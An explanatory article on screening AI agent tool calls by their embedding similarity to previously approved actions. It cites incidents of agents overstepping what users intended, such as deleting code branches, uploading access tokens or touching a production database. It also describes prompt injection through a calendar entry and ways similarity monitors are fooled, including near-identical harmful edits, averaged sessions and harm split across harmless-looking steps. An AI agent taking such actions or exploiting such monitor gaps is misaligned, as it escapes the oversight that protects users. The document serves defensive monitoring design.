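# Using similarity to known-safe behaviour to decide which AI agent actions get closer review

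## Why agent actions are sorted before review, and how similarity would do it

Sorting by similarity is a way to decide which of an AI agent's proposed actions need closer review before they run. A program compares each proposed action with stored actions that people have already judged safe. If it closely resembles one of them, it runs at once. Otherwise, it goes to a slower check by a reasoning model, a person or both. The underlying techniques are long established in text search and anomaly detection, but their use on agents is newer. Coding assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon currently sort actions with fixed rules and language-model reviewers instead, so much of the evidence on whether similarity would work comes from related fields.

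### What an agent action is

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or sending messages to other agents. The model itself only produces text. To use a tool it writes a structured request, and the surrounding software carries the request out. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of a specification for connecting language models to outside software, gives the format: the name of a tool and a set of arguments. A request to run some of a project's tests might look like this:

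```json
{
  "name": "run_shell",
  "arguments": { "command": "pytest tests/billing" }
}
```

That is one agent action, and others change a file, query a database or send an email. The arguments matter at least as much as the tool's name, since the same tool with the command `rm -r tests/billing` would delete the tests. Someone can still stop a request after it is written and before it runs, and the specification recommends that a person always be able to do so.

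Most agent actions are routine. Anthropic had Claude label 998,481 tool calls from its public API, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as emailing a customer. But the exceptions can be harmful. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists some from Anthropic's internal incident log: agents deleted remote code branches after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to a compute cluster, and attempted migrations against a production database. In each case, the model took more initiative than the user had intended, with no attacker involved.

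### Why people cannot review them all

Two companies that tried the obvious safeguard, asking a person to approve every action, found that users approve almost every request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts; the company's March post gave 93%. In November, *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reported 97.1% for Kiro, Amazon's coding assistant.

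A 97% approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness on its own, because an attentive reviewer should also approve nearly all requests if nearly all are harmless. Other evidence about how people decide makes the rate worrying. The same Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they are quite willing to refuse when they think a request is worth reading. In Anthropic's trial with paid testers, people stopped only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), an experiment with a simulated day of 18 agent actions, participants approved between 40% and 67% of the overreaching actions that appeared in prompts, depending on how the experimenters had set up the permissions.

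Practitioners describe much the same thing. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 of them and then ran a survey. Of the 107 people who answered its questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them, and 20.6% approve by default (the answers overlap). A third said they had become less careful over time, which is probably an underestimate because it is self-reported. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the purpose of a faster tool.

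Longer-run evidence comes from code review, where people examine finished changes rather than single commands. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 reviewers through 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had written. Between the first and last tenth of the reviewers' experience, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The agents may have improved over those seven months, which would justify some of the rise in approvals, but the drop in comments fits fatigue better.

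Even a patient reviewer may not have enough information to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt for `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but authorises whatever code is in the script. Tired users also write standing permissions that are far too broad. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule pre-approving some shell commands. Many of those rules allow any Python or Node program, so in practice they allow almost anything. In Kiro, 13.4% of sessions began with every tool trusted. So when the policy is to ask about every action, at least some users tend to end up with an agent that asks about nothing.

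The alternative is to ask for human review less often and choose more carefully which actions need it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated policy and keeping human review for those that are high-impact, irreversible, external, novel or low in confidence. Similarity to known-safe behaviour offers a way to measure novelty, but it doesn't directly measure the other criteria.

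### A company with 10,000 actions a day

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, and 10 of them are harmful. These figures are invented, but the scale is realistic. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot, also with 10,000 actions, of OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent, Codex. Of these actions, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox (a closed environment that limits which files and networks a program can reach). An automated reviewer examined the other 720, approved 713 and denied 7. The 7 denied actions are only loosely comparable to the 10 harmful ones in the invented example, because a denied action is not necessarily harmful.

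Reading all 10,000 actions at 30 seconds each would take 83 hours, a full day's work for more than ten people. Each person would come across a harmful action about once every eight hours. If the company asked about only 15.8% of actions, the share for which Kiro sought permission before its recent change, reviewers would still have 1,580 prompts to read, which would take 13 hours.

Software review is much cheaper than human review, but the time it takes varies widely. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) timed safety checks for AI systems that control robots in simulation. Matching text against fixed rules took almost no time, a single call to a small specialised model took 0.12 to 0.60 seconds per episode, and a guard that reasoned over every low-level movement took about 23 seconds. Giri and Raina report a median under one second for Kiro's language-model review.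 A quick model review is therefore practical at 10,000 actions a day. The better argument for similarity is that a fast first filter frees long reasoning and human attention for the actions that need them, not that every model review is too slow.

### The basic rule

An encoder is a model that turns text into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings tend to have embeddings that are close together. OpenAI's *Vector embeddings* lists anomaly detection among the common uses of embeddings, along with search and classification by the most similar label. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic.

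The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings *a* and *b*:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The dot product *a* · *b* is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |*a*| is the length of *a*. The cosine is 1 for embeddings that point the same way, 0 for those at right angles, and −1 for those that point in opposite directions. Subtracting the cosine from 1 gives a distance.

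The approved set is the stored collection of embeddings of actions that were safe on inspection. For a new action *x*, the program computes the distance to every member of the set and keeps the smallest, which belongs to the nearest neighbour. That smallest distance is the distance score, *s*(*x*). The rule is then very short:

- if *s*(*x*) is at or below a threshold *t*, the action runs with no further examination (fast approval);
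- if *s*(*x*) is above *t*, the action goes to a deeper check.

Suppose the approved set has two members, "run the billing tests" at (0.96, 0.28) and "read the server log" at (0.60, 0.80), and the threshold is 0.10. An agent proposes three actions, whose embeddings are made up for this example.

| Proposed action | Embedding | Cosine with "run the billing tests" | Cosine with "read the server log" | Distance score | Result |
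|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the invoice tests | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.04 | Fast approval |
| Email the customer list to an outside address | (−0.60, 0.80) | −0.35 | 0.28 | 0.72 | Deeper check |
| Delete the billing tests | (0.92, 0.39) | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.01 | Fast approval |

For the first row, the dot product with "run the billing tests" is 1.00 × 0.96 + 0.00 × 0.28 = 0.96. Both embeddings have length 1, so the cosine is also 0.96 and the distance is 0.04.

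The first two results are what a designer would want. The third is a collision, in which two actions with different effects have embeddings close enough to count as a match. "Run the billing tests" and "delete the billing tests" differ by only one word, and an encoder that responds mostly to topic could well give them similar embeddings. The method's prospects depend mostly on how often this happens with real encoders and actions, which is an empirical question.

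Comparing embeddings is fast enough for this use. OpenAI's *Introducing text and code embeddings* points out that a developer can compute the stored embeddings in advance, after which each comparison is only a dot product. For very large sets, vector databases find approximate nearest neighbours without checking every entry.

A similar rule already exists. In *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025), each guard first looks up similar past cases, using a similarity threshold and a fixed number of top matches. If those cases were risky, or the system had been unsure about them, the guard switches to a more cautious setting with a larger reasoning budget. The basic rule goes further, because a close match ends the examination instead of adjusting how thorough it is.

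### Two errors with different costs

The rule can make two kinds of error. It can give fast approval to a harmful action (a false approval) or send a harmless action to a deeper check (a needless escalation).

Suppose the rule in the example company escalates 8 of the 10 harmful actions and 5% of the 9,990 harmless ones each day. It then makes 2 false approvals and about 500 needless escalations. About one in 63 of the actions reviewers see is harmful, compared with one in 1,000 before. This is a large improvement, but the rule makes about 502 mistakes a day, while approving everything would make 10. Counting mistakes is useless here because a false approval does much more harm than a needless escalation.

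A needless escalation takes a little of a reviewer's time. At $60 an hour, 30 seconds of review costs 50 cents. The loss can be even smaller when the reviewer is a model. Anthropic says a wrong refusal by its automated check usually sets the agent back by a single retry, because the agent is told why it was refused and generally finds another route. Less visibly, each needless escalation also adds to the volume of prompts that wears human reviewers down.

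A false approval may do no harm, if the action is easy to undo, or it may destroy a production database. Suppose the average harm is $10,000 and the deeper check, which costs 50 cents, would have caught the problem. Fast approval is then worthwhile only for actions whose chance of being harmful is below 0.50 / 10,000, or 1 in 20,000. The company's overall rate is 1 in 1,000, so actions approved for their closeness to the approved set must be at least twenty times safer than average. For 9,500 fast approvals a day, that means no more than about one harmful action every two days. If the average harm were only $100, the break-even chance would be 1 in 200, and checking a typical action would not be worth 50 cents. The break-even chance depends heavily on the size of the possible harm, which a distance score does not measure.

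### Neighbouring methods

Checking an action's similarity to known-safe actions uses the same calculation as matching it against known attacks, but with the opposite kind of stored examples. An attack matcher stores harmful examples and blocks whatever resembles them, so it misses kinds of harm that nobody has recorded. A system that stores safe examples sends these unrecorded cases to closer review unless they resemble something safe, but it also sends harmless actions that are new. Some designs store both kinds of example. The guard in *Membrane* (2026) stores unsafe patterns together with conditions under which a similar-looking request is safe, and a clear match with a safe condition overrides the block. *TraceAegis* (2025) also uses normal behaviour as its reference, but it classifies a whole sequence of tool calls as normal or abnormal.

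An exact allowlist approves only what someone has written down. With `pytest tests/billing` on the list, `pytest tests/invoices` still needs permission. People get round this with wildcards, and so end up with rules that admit every Python program. Similarity would extend approval to the invoice tests without anyone writing a pattern. However, a person can read an allowlist to see what it permits, but can't do the same for the region within 0.10 of several thousand embeddings. Lists are also useful in practice. In Amazon's internal use of Kiro's new system, permission rules handled around 70% of actions before any model was involved.

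A reasoning judge is a language model that works out what an action would do. Anthropic instructs its judge to weigh an action's real-world impact over the text of the command, so if an agent writes a program to a file and then runs the file, the judge examines the program. An embedding of the command alone does not capture what the program does. Two calls to `python3 setup.py` have identical embeddings, and so a distance of zero, even if someone rewrote the script in between.

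## Choosing the approved examples and what part of an action to embed

The method assumes that actions close together in embedding space have similar consequences, and the rewritten `setup.py` is an extreme exception. If an action lies close to an approved one but has a different effect, it runs without review. Actions with the same effect don't need to lie close together, because the worst result is a needless escalation. A designer can make the assumption hold more often by choosing carefully which text to embed and which examples to store.

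### Small edits with large effects

A single path, recipient or number often determines whether an action is harmless. Each row of the table below gives an invented approved action, an edit that changes its effect, and a rewording that keeps its effect. The overlap is the number of words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both, with paths split at the slashes.

| Approved action | Edit with a different effect | Overlap | Rewording with the same effect | Overlap |
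|---|---|---|---|---|
| `rm -r /srv/app/tmp` | `rm -r /srv/app/data` | 0.67 | `find /srv/app/tmp -delete` | 0.43 |
| Send the March invoice to dana@ourfirm.com | Send the March invoice to dan@otherfirm.com | 0.71 | Email dana@ourfirm.com the invoice for March | 0.50 |
| Refund $40 to order 1182 | Refund $4,000 to order 1182 | 0.67 | Give the customer on order 1182 back $40 | 0.30 |
| `cp --no-clobber report.csv /backup` | `cp report.csv /backup` | 0.75 | `rsync --ignore-existing report.csv /backup` | 0.33 |

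(The flag `--no-clobber` stops `cp` from overwriting an existing file.) In every row, the edit that changes the effect shares more words with the approved action than the harmless rewording does. These pairs illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is. An encoder that tracked meaning would still place the rewording closer to the approved action, so the problem depends on whether real encoders do this.

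In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) tested this on a deployed agent system with a "drift guard", which compared a rewritten instruction with the original and raised an alarm if their cosine similarity fell below 0.60. Frias gave it 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and it raised no alarms. One rewrite changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and still scored 0.96. A stricter cutoff would not have helped much, because the 56 bad rewrites scored between 0.83 and 0.9997, while 15 faithful ones scored between 0.87 and 0.99. The drug reversal, at a distance of 0.04, would also get fast approval under the 0.10 distance threshold from the earlier example.

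Frias also measured which kinds of edit were hardest to catch, using AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen bad rewrite looks more distant than a randomly chosen faithful one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and below 0.5 the bad rewrites tend to look closer than the faithful ones. On two sets of instructions, changes of quantity scored 0.160 and 0.067, and weakening "must" to "should" scored 0.000 and 0.125. Negation scored 0.433 and 0.442, which is near chance.

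Despite these results, embeddings can carry information about meaning. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the two strongest of nine encoder configurations reached AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.90. But real reversals usually keep most of the wording and real paraphrases usually don't, so the effect of wording outweighs the effect of meaning. Frias tried to correct for this with a formula that combined cosine and word overlap. It scored 0.750 on one set of instructions but 0.533, close to chance, on a set written separately.

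The study used only ten pairs per condition, one annotator and one deployed system, so I would be cautious about its exact numbers. However, larger studies of encoders support the same conclusion.

### Negation, numbers and identifiers

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, gave nine encoders a headline about polar bear DNA, a close paraphrase of it and its negation. Eight placed the negation closer than the paraphrase to the original, and the ninth scored the two equally. The encoders did better over a whole dataset. Where human raters had judged two sentences nearly equivalent, the encoders placed the paraphrase closer than the negation in 77% of cases on average.

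Other small edits may be harder for encoders to detect than negation. *ALEE* (2026), a test built from pairs of sentences with one small change, found that encoders detected negation more easily than antonyms, more general words or swapped roles, though no model was perfect. Swapped roles matter a great deal in commands. For example, `cp old.db new.db` and `cp new.db old.db` contain the same words, but one of them overwrites the file the user wanted to keep.

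Extra training can help encoders handle negation. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) describes fine-tuning encoders on examples of negation and hedging written by a language model. Cao gives more weight to the parts of an embedding that respond to negation. But an improvement on English sentences may not carry over to a flag such as `--no-clobber`, so a designer would have to test it on commands.

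Encoders are weaker still on numbers. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differed only in a number. For example, for a question about who owns over 15% of a company, the answers gave stakes of 20% and 5%. Thirteen encoders placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. On four-digit numbers, they did no better than chance. Encoders built from large language models averaged 56%, compared with 51% for older designs, and one reached 74% on decimals such as 0.8.

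That test requires an encoder to relate a number to a condition, which is harder than noticing that two numbers differ. In *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, Opitz and Michail (2026) ran a simpler test of whether nearby quantities have nearby embeddings. In two widely used encoders they examined closely, "2.5 meters" was closer to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters", apparently because the strings look alike. The best of 24 encoders ordered 75% of comparisons correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and newer or larger models weren't clearly better. *TabEmbed* (2026) reports large gains from training an encoder on tables. For a refund, though, it is easier to read the amount and check it against a limit.

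The evidence on names and identifiers comes from search, where people have long compared embeddings with plain word matching. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) reports that embeddings tend to blur rare names and serial numbers. In *Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries* (2025), encoders with up to 8 billion parameters missed entities that short passages mentioned directly. Word matching did better on queries about particular entities but much worse on abstract ones. *Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026) finds a similar split in code search. Embeddings still lead only on queries that name no rare identifier, and combining the two methods beats either alone.

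If a search engine confuses `staging-db-2` with `prod-db-2`, the user can ignore the poor result, but a similarity filter that makes the same mistake may approve a change to the wrong database. The findings on search therefore support comparing identifiers exactly and using embeddings for free text.

### Which parts of an action to use

The simplest option is to record only which tool the agent calls. An exact comparison of tool names, which needs no encoder, can distinguish reading a calendar from sending an email, but not one email from another. Adding how often and when an agent uses each tool doesn't seem to help much. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, Shavit (2026) built profiles of simulated users from tool frequency, timing and the variety of arguments, then measured how far new behaviour was from them. With the threshold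 set to flag 5% of normal behaviour, the profiles caught 7% to 12% of hijacked calls, compared with the 5% that random flagging would have caught.

A check against the user's request caught 76% at the same rate of false alarms. In Shavit's system, a language model reads the request before the agent starts and writes a plan listing the tools the task needs and any argument values the request determines. Ordinary code then compares each call with this plan. In one test, the user asked who was invited to an event, and the calendar entry contained a hidden instruction to email an attacker. The plan listed only calendar and contact lookups, so the check blocked `send_email`. The email might have closely resembled hundreds of approved ones. It was wrong because the user's request didn't call for it, and an embedding of the action alone leaves out the request.

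Embedding the request and the action together might let a long request dominate the embedding, and would make two different actions under the same request look even more alike. Checking specific values seems safer. *Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to check whether sensitive values, such as recipients and account numbers, come from the user's request or from earlier tool outputs. Combined with a check that each call fits the task and a method of planning with separate groups of tools, this cut the success rate of one attack from 10.3% to zero with GPT-4o-mini. That attack hid instructions in tool descriptions, which the checks don't take as input. An address planted in an email that the agent had opened could pass the check on where values come from, because it would come from an earlier tool output.

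Shavit also sorted 69 tools by what they can do. Of these, 44 only read the user's own data, 24 write something or act on the outside world, and one fetches web pages. Letting the 44 through unchecked did not raise the rate at which attacks reached a harmful step. When the system combined that exemption with a list of planned tools and limits on arguments, attack success fell from 45.7% to 4.3%, but it blocked 8.8% of legitimate tasks. These figures come from replaying the logs of a 2024 model, so they may not hold for current agents. Still, they suggest that most of the work of building an approved set should go into actions that write or send.

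An entry in the approved set could then look like this:

```json
{
  "must_match": {
    "tool": "send_email",
    "recipient_domain": "ourfirm.com",
    "attachments": 0
  },
  "limits": { "recipients": 5 },
  "embed": "Weekly build status: all tests passed",
  "task": "report build results",
  "approved_by": "security review"
}
```

The program would compare distances only after the exact fields matched and the number of recipients was within the limit. For `python3 setup.py`, the exact fields should include a hash of the script (a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file does). Choosing these fields brings back some of the work of writing an allowlist, which similarity was supposed to avoid, but someone needs to do it only once per tool, not once per command.

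### What embedded content adds

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) provides the fullest comparison of metadata with content. Zavrak represented each tool call in two ways. The metadata version held the tool's name, a hash of the arguments and the length of the response. The content version held separate embeddings of the arguments and the response, both from a small general-purpose encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2. Zavrak then trained various classifiers to separate normal sessions from attacked ones.

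The main dataset, RAS-Eval, has 605 normal sessions and 3,797 attacked ones, covering 80 tasks such as managing files and calendars. The second, ATBench, has 502 normal and 497 unsafe sessions. It is harder because its attacks are subtler and its sessions are short, typically two or three calls. AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen attacked session gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one.

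| Dataset | Input | Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAS-Eval | Metadata | Graph network | 0.640 |
| RAS-Eval | Embedded content | Graph network | 0.917 |
| RAS-Eval | Embedded content | Logistic regression | 0.917 |
| RAS-Eval | Embedded content | Tree ensemble | 0.975 |
| ATBench | Embedded content | Tree ensemble | 0.784 |

A graph network uses the connections between calls, while a tree ensemble, which combines the votes of many decision trees, had only pooled embeddings here. The simpler methods did as well or better, so most of the useful information was in the embeddings. The best result on RAS-Eval corresponds to catching 93% of attacked sessions while flagging 7% of normal ones. On ATBench, the best classifier caught 61% and wrongly flagged 21%, which would mean many needless escalations for modest protection.

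Zavrak's 0.975 came from classifiers trained on thousands of labelled attacks, which let them learn which features of an embedding separate attacks from normal use. A similarity filter has no labelled attacks to learn from and treats every kind of difference from the safe examples alike, so 0.975 shouldn't be read as its performance. Zavrak also tried training a network on normal sessions first and then adding labels, but this didn't reduce the number of labelled attacks it needed. With a tenth of the labels on RAS-Eval, it reached 0.686, against 0.800 for a network that skipped the first stage.

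The classifiers also ran after each session had ended, when every response was available. A filter that decides before an action runs has no response to embed, so the most relevant results are for attacks that altered only the inputs to tools, such as by replacing a file path. The graph network caught 36.8% of these (21 of 57), compared with 86.9% of attacks that altered both inputs and outputs. The 36.8% figure is uncertain because it comes from a single run, but a plausible explanation is that changing one path barely changes the embedding of the arguments.

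The results also call for caution because all the attacks in RAS-Eval targeted one language model, while the normal sessions came from eight. A classifier could therefore have picked up that model's writing style. Zavrak checked that metadata did not reveal the model but could not rule out that the content did. The encoder also received only the first 512 characters of each text. A similarity filter with the same limit would produce the same embedding for a long shell script with or without a destructive last line.

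### Testing on new tasks

Zavrak also found that the usual way of testing such systems inflated their scores. It assigns sessions to the training and test sets at random, so both contain sessions from the same tasks, and the classifiers had partly learned which tools went with which tasks. On RAS-Eval, the AUROC from metadata was 0.898 with a random split, but fell to 0.640 when Zavrak kept all sessions from a given task in the same set. With embedded content, it fell from 0.992 to 0.891.

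A nearest-neighbour rule is probably at least as exposed to this problem, because a random split can leave near-copies of the test actions in the approved set. Superlinked's *A hijacked AI agent still has valid credentials. Check its behavior instead* is an extreme example. Its demonstration uses a similarity filter and two other models. It flagged three attacks and none of 15 normal actions, but those 15 actions were the baseline itself, so each had an exact match. The other test of single actions, *Agent Action Classifier* (Vadlapati, 2025), reports 100% accuracy on a small handmade dataset that the author calls illustrative.

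Some overlap between tasks is realistic, since a company's agents will run the same tests every day. A sensible evaluation would report results for recurring and new tasks separately. The first shows how much review the filter saves in routine work, and the second shows how it behaves when a team gives its agent a new job. Frias adds that someone other than the system's builders should write some of the test pairs, because the attempted repair did so badly on separately written instructions.

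### Whole sessions and the problem with averaging

A single embedding for a whole session would capture context that single actions lack. The simplest way to make one is to average the embeddings of the steps, but this hides a lone bad step. Suppose a session has *n* steps, of which *n* − 1 are ordinary, with embedding (1, 0), and one is harmful, with embedding (0, 1). The average is ((*n* − 1)/*n*, 1/*n*), and its cosine with an ordinary session is

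(*n* − 1) / √((*n* − 1)² + 1)

For ten steps, the cosine similarity is 9/√82, or 0.994, which gives a distance of 0.006. The harmful step alone has a distance of 1. With a threshold of 0.10, the average passes in any session of four or more steps.

Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, ran into this problem with three standard anomaly detectors, which learned only from normal sessions and so are closer to an approved set than Zavrak's classifiers are. Advani scored them by F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of flagged sessions that are anomalous) and recall *R* (the share of anomalous sessions that get flagged):

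F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

On averaged embeddings, the detectors had F1 scores of 0.53, 0.55 and 0.69. Two of the three did worse than flagging every session would, and the third did only slightly better. The test set had 1,000 normal sessions and 836 anomalous ones, so flagging everything gives a precision of 836/1,836, or 0.455, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.63. With equal numbers of normal and anomalous sessions, that F1 would be 0.67.

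F1 understates how useful the third detector is, however. Its precision of 0.86 and recall of 0.57 imply that it caught roughly 480 of the 836 anomalies and flagged only about 80 of the 1,000 normal sessions, which is much more useful than flagging everything. By the same calculation, the other two detectors flagged normal sessions slightly more often than anomalous ones.

Advani's own model, which processes the steps in order, scored 0.92. It was trained on normal sessions both to match a session with its task and to reconstruct the steps. This worked better than training on matching alone (0.82) or reconstruction alone (0.75). The model takes 32 milliseconds on a graphics processor, which is fast enough for a first filter. Its F1 was 0.87 on sessions with 11 or more steps, compared with 0.96 on those with two to five.

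GPT-5 wrote the 836 anomalies by inserting one to three wrong steps into normal sessions. Many of these steps are odd but not dangerous, such as searching for new applications in the middle of changing a phone plan. Anomalies from a single source may also share features that make them easy to spot. On two outside collections of real failures and attacks, the model flagged 86% and 92% of sessions. But neither collection included normal sessions, so these results don't measure false alarms.

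### Harm spread over several ordinary steps

Scoring every step and keeping the largest distance solves the averaging problem only when at least one step looks unusual. Suppose an agent exports a customer table, as it does every night, compresses the file, and copies it to the public folder where it normally puts documentation. Together these steps make the customer data public, but if each one is within 0.10 of an approved action, the largest distance is no more than 0.10.

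*When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (2026) defines this kind of attack as one in which every fragment is benign when a monitor examines it alone, but the object assembled from the fragments is malicious. No threshold on single steps can fix this, because no single step contains the information that would reveal the harm. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) addresses when to intervene, giving a monitor credit for stopping a session at any point between the first harmful commitment and the completion of the overall goal. In the example, the export is routine and stopping it would be a false alarm, so the copy is the step to catch.

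*TraceAegis* takes earlier steps into account by learning rules from normal sessions instead of measuring distances. It works out which tools normally follow which, and a language model summarises the conditions under which each sequence occurs, for example that knee pain leads to an orthopaedic referral. A new session must follow a known sequence and meet its conditions. In a simulated clinic, the system with GPT-OSS-120B caught 149 of 150 sessions that used a familiar order of tools with the wrong content. In a company's internal attack exercise, it caught 132 of 140 altered sequences. The results depended on the language model. In the clinic, F1 was about 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B and 0.81 with the smaller Gemma 3. The approach also suits agents with fixed workflows better than coding assistants, whose sequences vary much more.

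Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, instead fine-tuned a small language model on more than 60,000 sessions, half of them with an error inserted. Fine-tuning raised the model's macro-F1, an average of the scores for normal and anomalous sessions, from 70% to 82%, and raised how often it identified the faulty step from 6% to 54%. On a type of task absent from its training data, it detected errors about as well as a model trained on that type, but was worse at locating them. The errors were mostly reliability failures, such as needless loops or carrying on after the task was done, so it is unclear how well the model would detect attacks.

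*Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) describes a third approach, which monitors the agent's internal activations as the session develops. This adds 0.14 to 0.56 seconds per step, but companies that use a model through an API generally don't have access to those activations.

A similarity filter can use a simpler version of these ideas by keeping a short record of what the agent has already done in the session. An approved example of copying a file to the public folder could apply only if the agent has not read customer data earlier in the session. Such conditions catch only the combinations of actions that somebody thought of. To catch the rest, the deeper check needs to examine the whole session, and the filter needs some criterion for sending the session to that check.

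### Whose behaviour counts as normal

An approved set can cover a whole company or only one tool, user or task. A company-wide set grows quickly and means fewer harmless actions are escalated, but an action approved in one setting can then avoid closer review in another where it is unsafe. For example, deleting a database table is routine for an agent that resets a test environment but disastrous for one that handles billing.

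Narrow sets avoid this but have too few examples. If a company has 10,000 approved actions, 20 tools and 50 users, dividing the actions by both tool and user leaves an average of ten examples per set, and many sets would be empty. Dividing by tool and environment seems a better starting point, since these affect consequences most directly. A separate set for each user makes sense mainly where people's jobs differ a lot. Shavit's weak results with individual profiles also suggest that what is usual for a user is a poor guide to what is safe.

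It also matters who judged the stored actions to be safe. The most convenient source is the log of actions that users have already approved, but reviewers in Anthropic's trial stopped only 13.6% of harmful actions. At that rate, if 10 in 10,000 actions are harmful, a set built from approvals will contain about 8.6 harmful examples per 10,000. The absence of an incident is also weak evidence that an action was safe, since a leaked file may go unnoticed for months.

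Collections assembled by experts need checking too. Liu and colleagues started from 37,625 supposedly correct agent sessions, and a model that checked their reasoning rejected about one in twelve. Most of those faults were presumably harmless, but a label such as "expert demonstration" can still be unreliable. A safer policy is to add an action to the approved examples only after it has passed the deeper check, and to require a person's approval too if it writes, sends or deletes something important.

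This care is worthwhile because a harmful example in the approved set does more damage than a single missed review. If a tired user approves one forced overwrite of a shared code branch, the damage may stop there. If that approval enters the approved set, every similar overwrite gets fast approval from then on. At three a week, that would be 156 unreviewed overwrites in a year. Many good examples nearby don't prevent this, because the basic rule uses only the nearest neighbour, which for another forced overwrite will be the bad example.

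## Measuring distance, and what out-of-distribution detection has shown

Scoring an action against more than just its nearest approved example can limit the damage from one harmful example in the approved set, but it also sends safe actions to closer review when few approved examples resemble them.

### Four ways to score distance

Let *z* be the embedding of a new action and *z*₁ to *z*ₙ the embeddings in the approved set, all scaled to length 1. The main candidates are:

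- Highest cosine similarity: 1 − max cos(*z*, *z*ᵢ). This is the basic rule. It assumes that every stored action is safe and that whatever lies near it is safe too.
- Distance to the *k*-th neighbour: 1 − cos(*z*, *z*₍ₖ₎), where *z*₍ₖ₎ is the *k*-th closest stored action. It assumes that safe actions come in groups of at least *k*.
- Average of the top *k*: the mean distance to the *k* closest stored actions. The assumption is similar, except that one very close match can partly make up for distant ones.
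- Mahalanobis distance: √((*z* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*)). Here *μ* is the mean of the approved set and *Σ* is its covariance matrix, which records how much the entries vary and how they vary together. The score gives the distance from the mean in units of the usual spread in that direction. It assumes that the approved set forms one roughly elliptical cloud.

Suppose the approved set has five actions, again with made-up embeddings. Four are routine: "run the invoice tests" at (1.00, 0.00), "run the billing tests" at (0.96, 0.28), "run the login tests" at (0.96, −0.28) and "read the server log" at (0.60, 0.80). A reviewer approved the fifth, "email the customer list to an outside address" at (−0.60, 0.80), by mistake. An agent now proposes to run the refund tests, at (0.99, 0.14), and to email the supplier list to an outside address, at (−0.28, 0.96).

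| Score, with *k* = 3 | Run the refund tests | Email the supplier list |
|---|---|---|
| Highest cosine similarity, as a distance | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Distance to the third neighbour | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| Average of the top three | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.67 | 1.57 |

The email's three smallest distances are 0.06, 0.40 and 1.00. With a threshold of 0.10, the basic rule approves the email because of the one bad example, while the two scores that use three neighbours escalate it. All three methods approve the refund tests.

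The Mahalanobis distance has a different scale and needs its own threshold, but no threshold works well here because "Read the server log", which belongs in the set, scores 1.62, higher than the new email. The mistaken example has pulled the mean towards itself and increased the variance in its direction. Without it, the email would score 11.07. One bad example would barely change the mean or covariance of a set of thousands, so this is mainly a weakness of small sets.

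All of these scores take little compute. Comparing a new action with 10,000 stored actions, using embeddings of 768 numbers, takes about 7.7 million multiplications, which a computer can do in milliseconds. The Mahalanobis distance uses only the mean and the inverse of the covariance matrix, so the time per comparison doesn't grow with the set. However, the matrix has an inverse only if there are more examples than dimensions, so at least 769 are needed here. A designer who keeps a separate set of ten examples for each tool and user can't use this distance without simplifying the matrix.

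### Deep nearest-neighbour detection

The *k*-th neighbour score became a standard way to recognise unfamiliar inputs through work on images. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, trained an image classifier and used the activations of its last hidden layer as embeddings. They scaled these to length 1, stored those of the training images, and measured the distance from each new image to its *k*-th neighbour. They set the threshold so that 95% of normal images passed. (They used straight-line distance, whose square is 2 − 2cos for embeddings of length 1, so it ranks neighbours in the same order as cosine similarity.)

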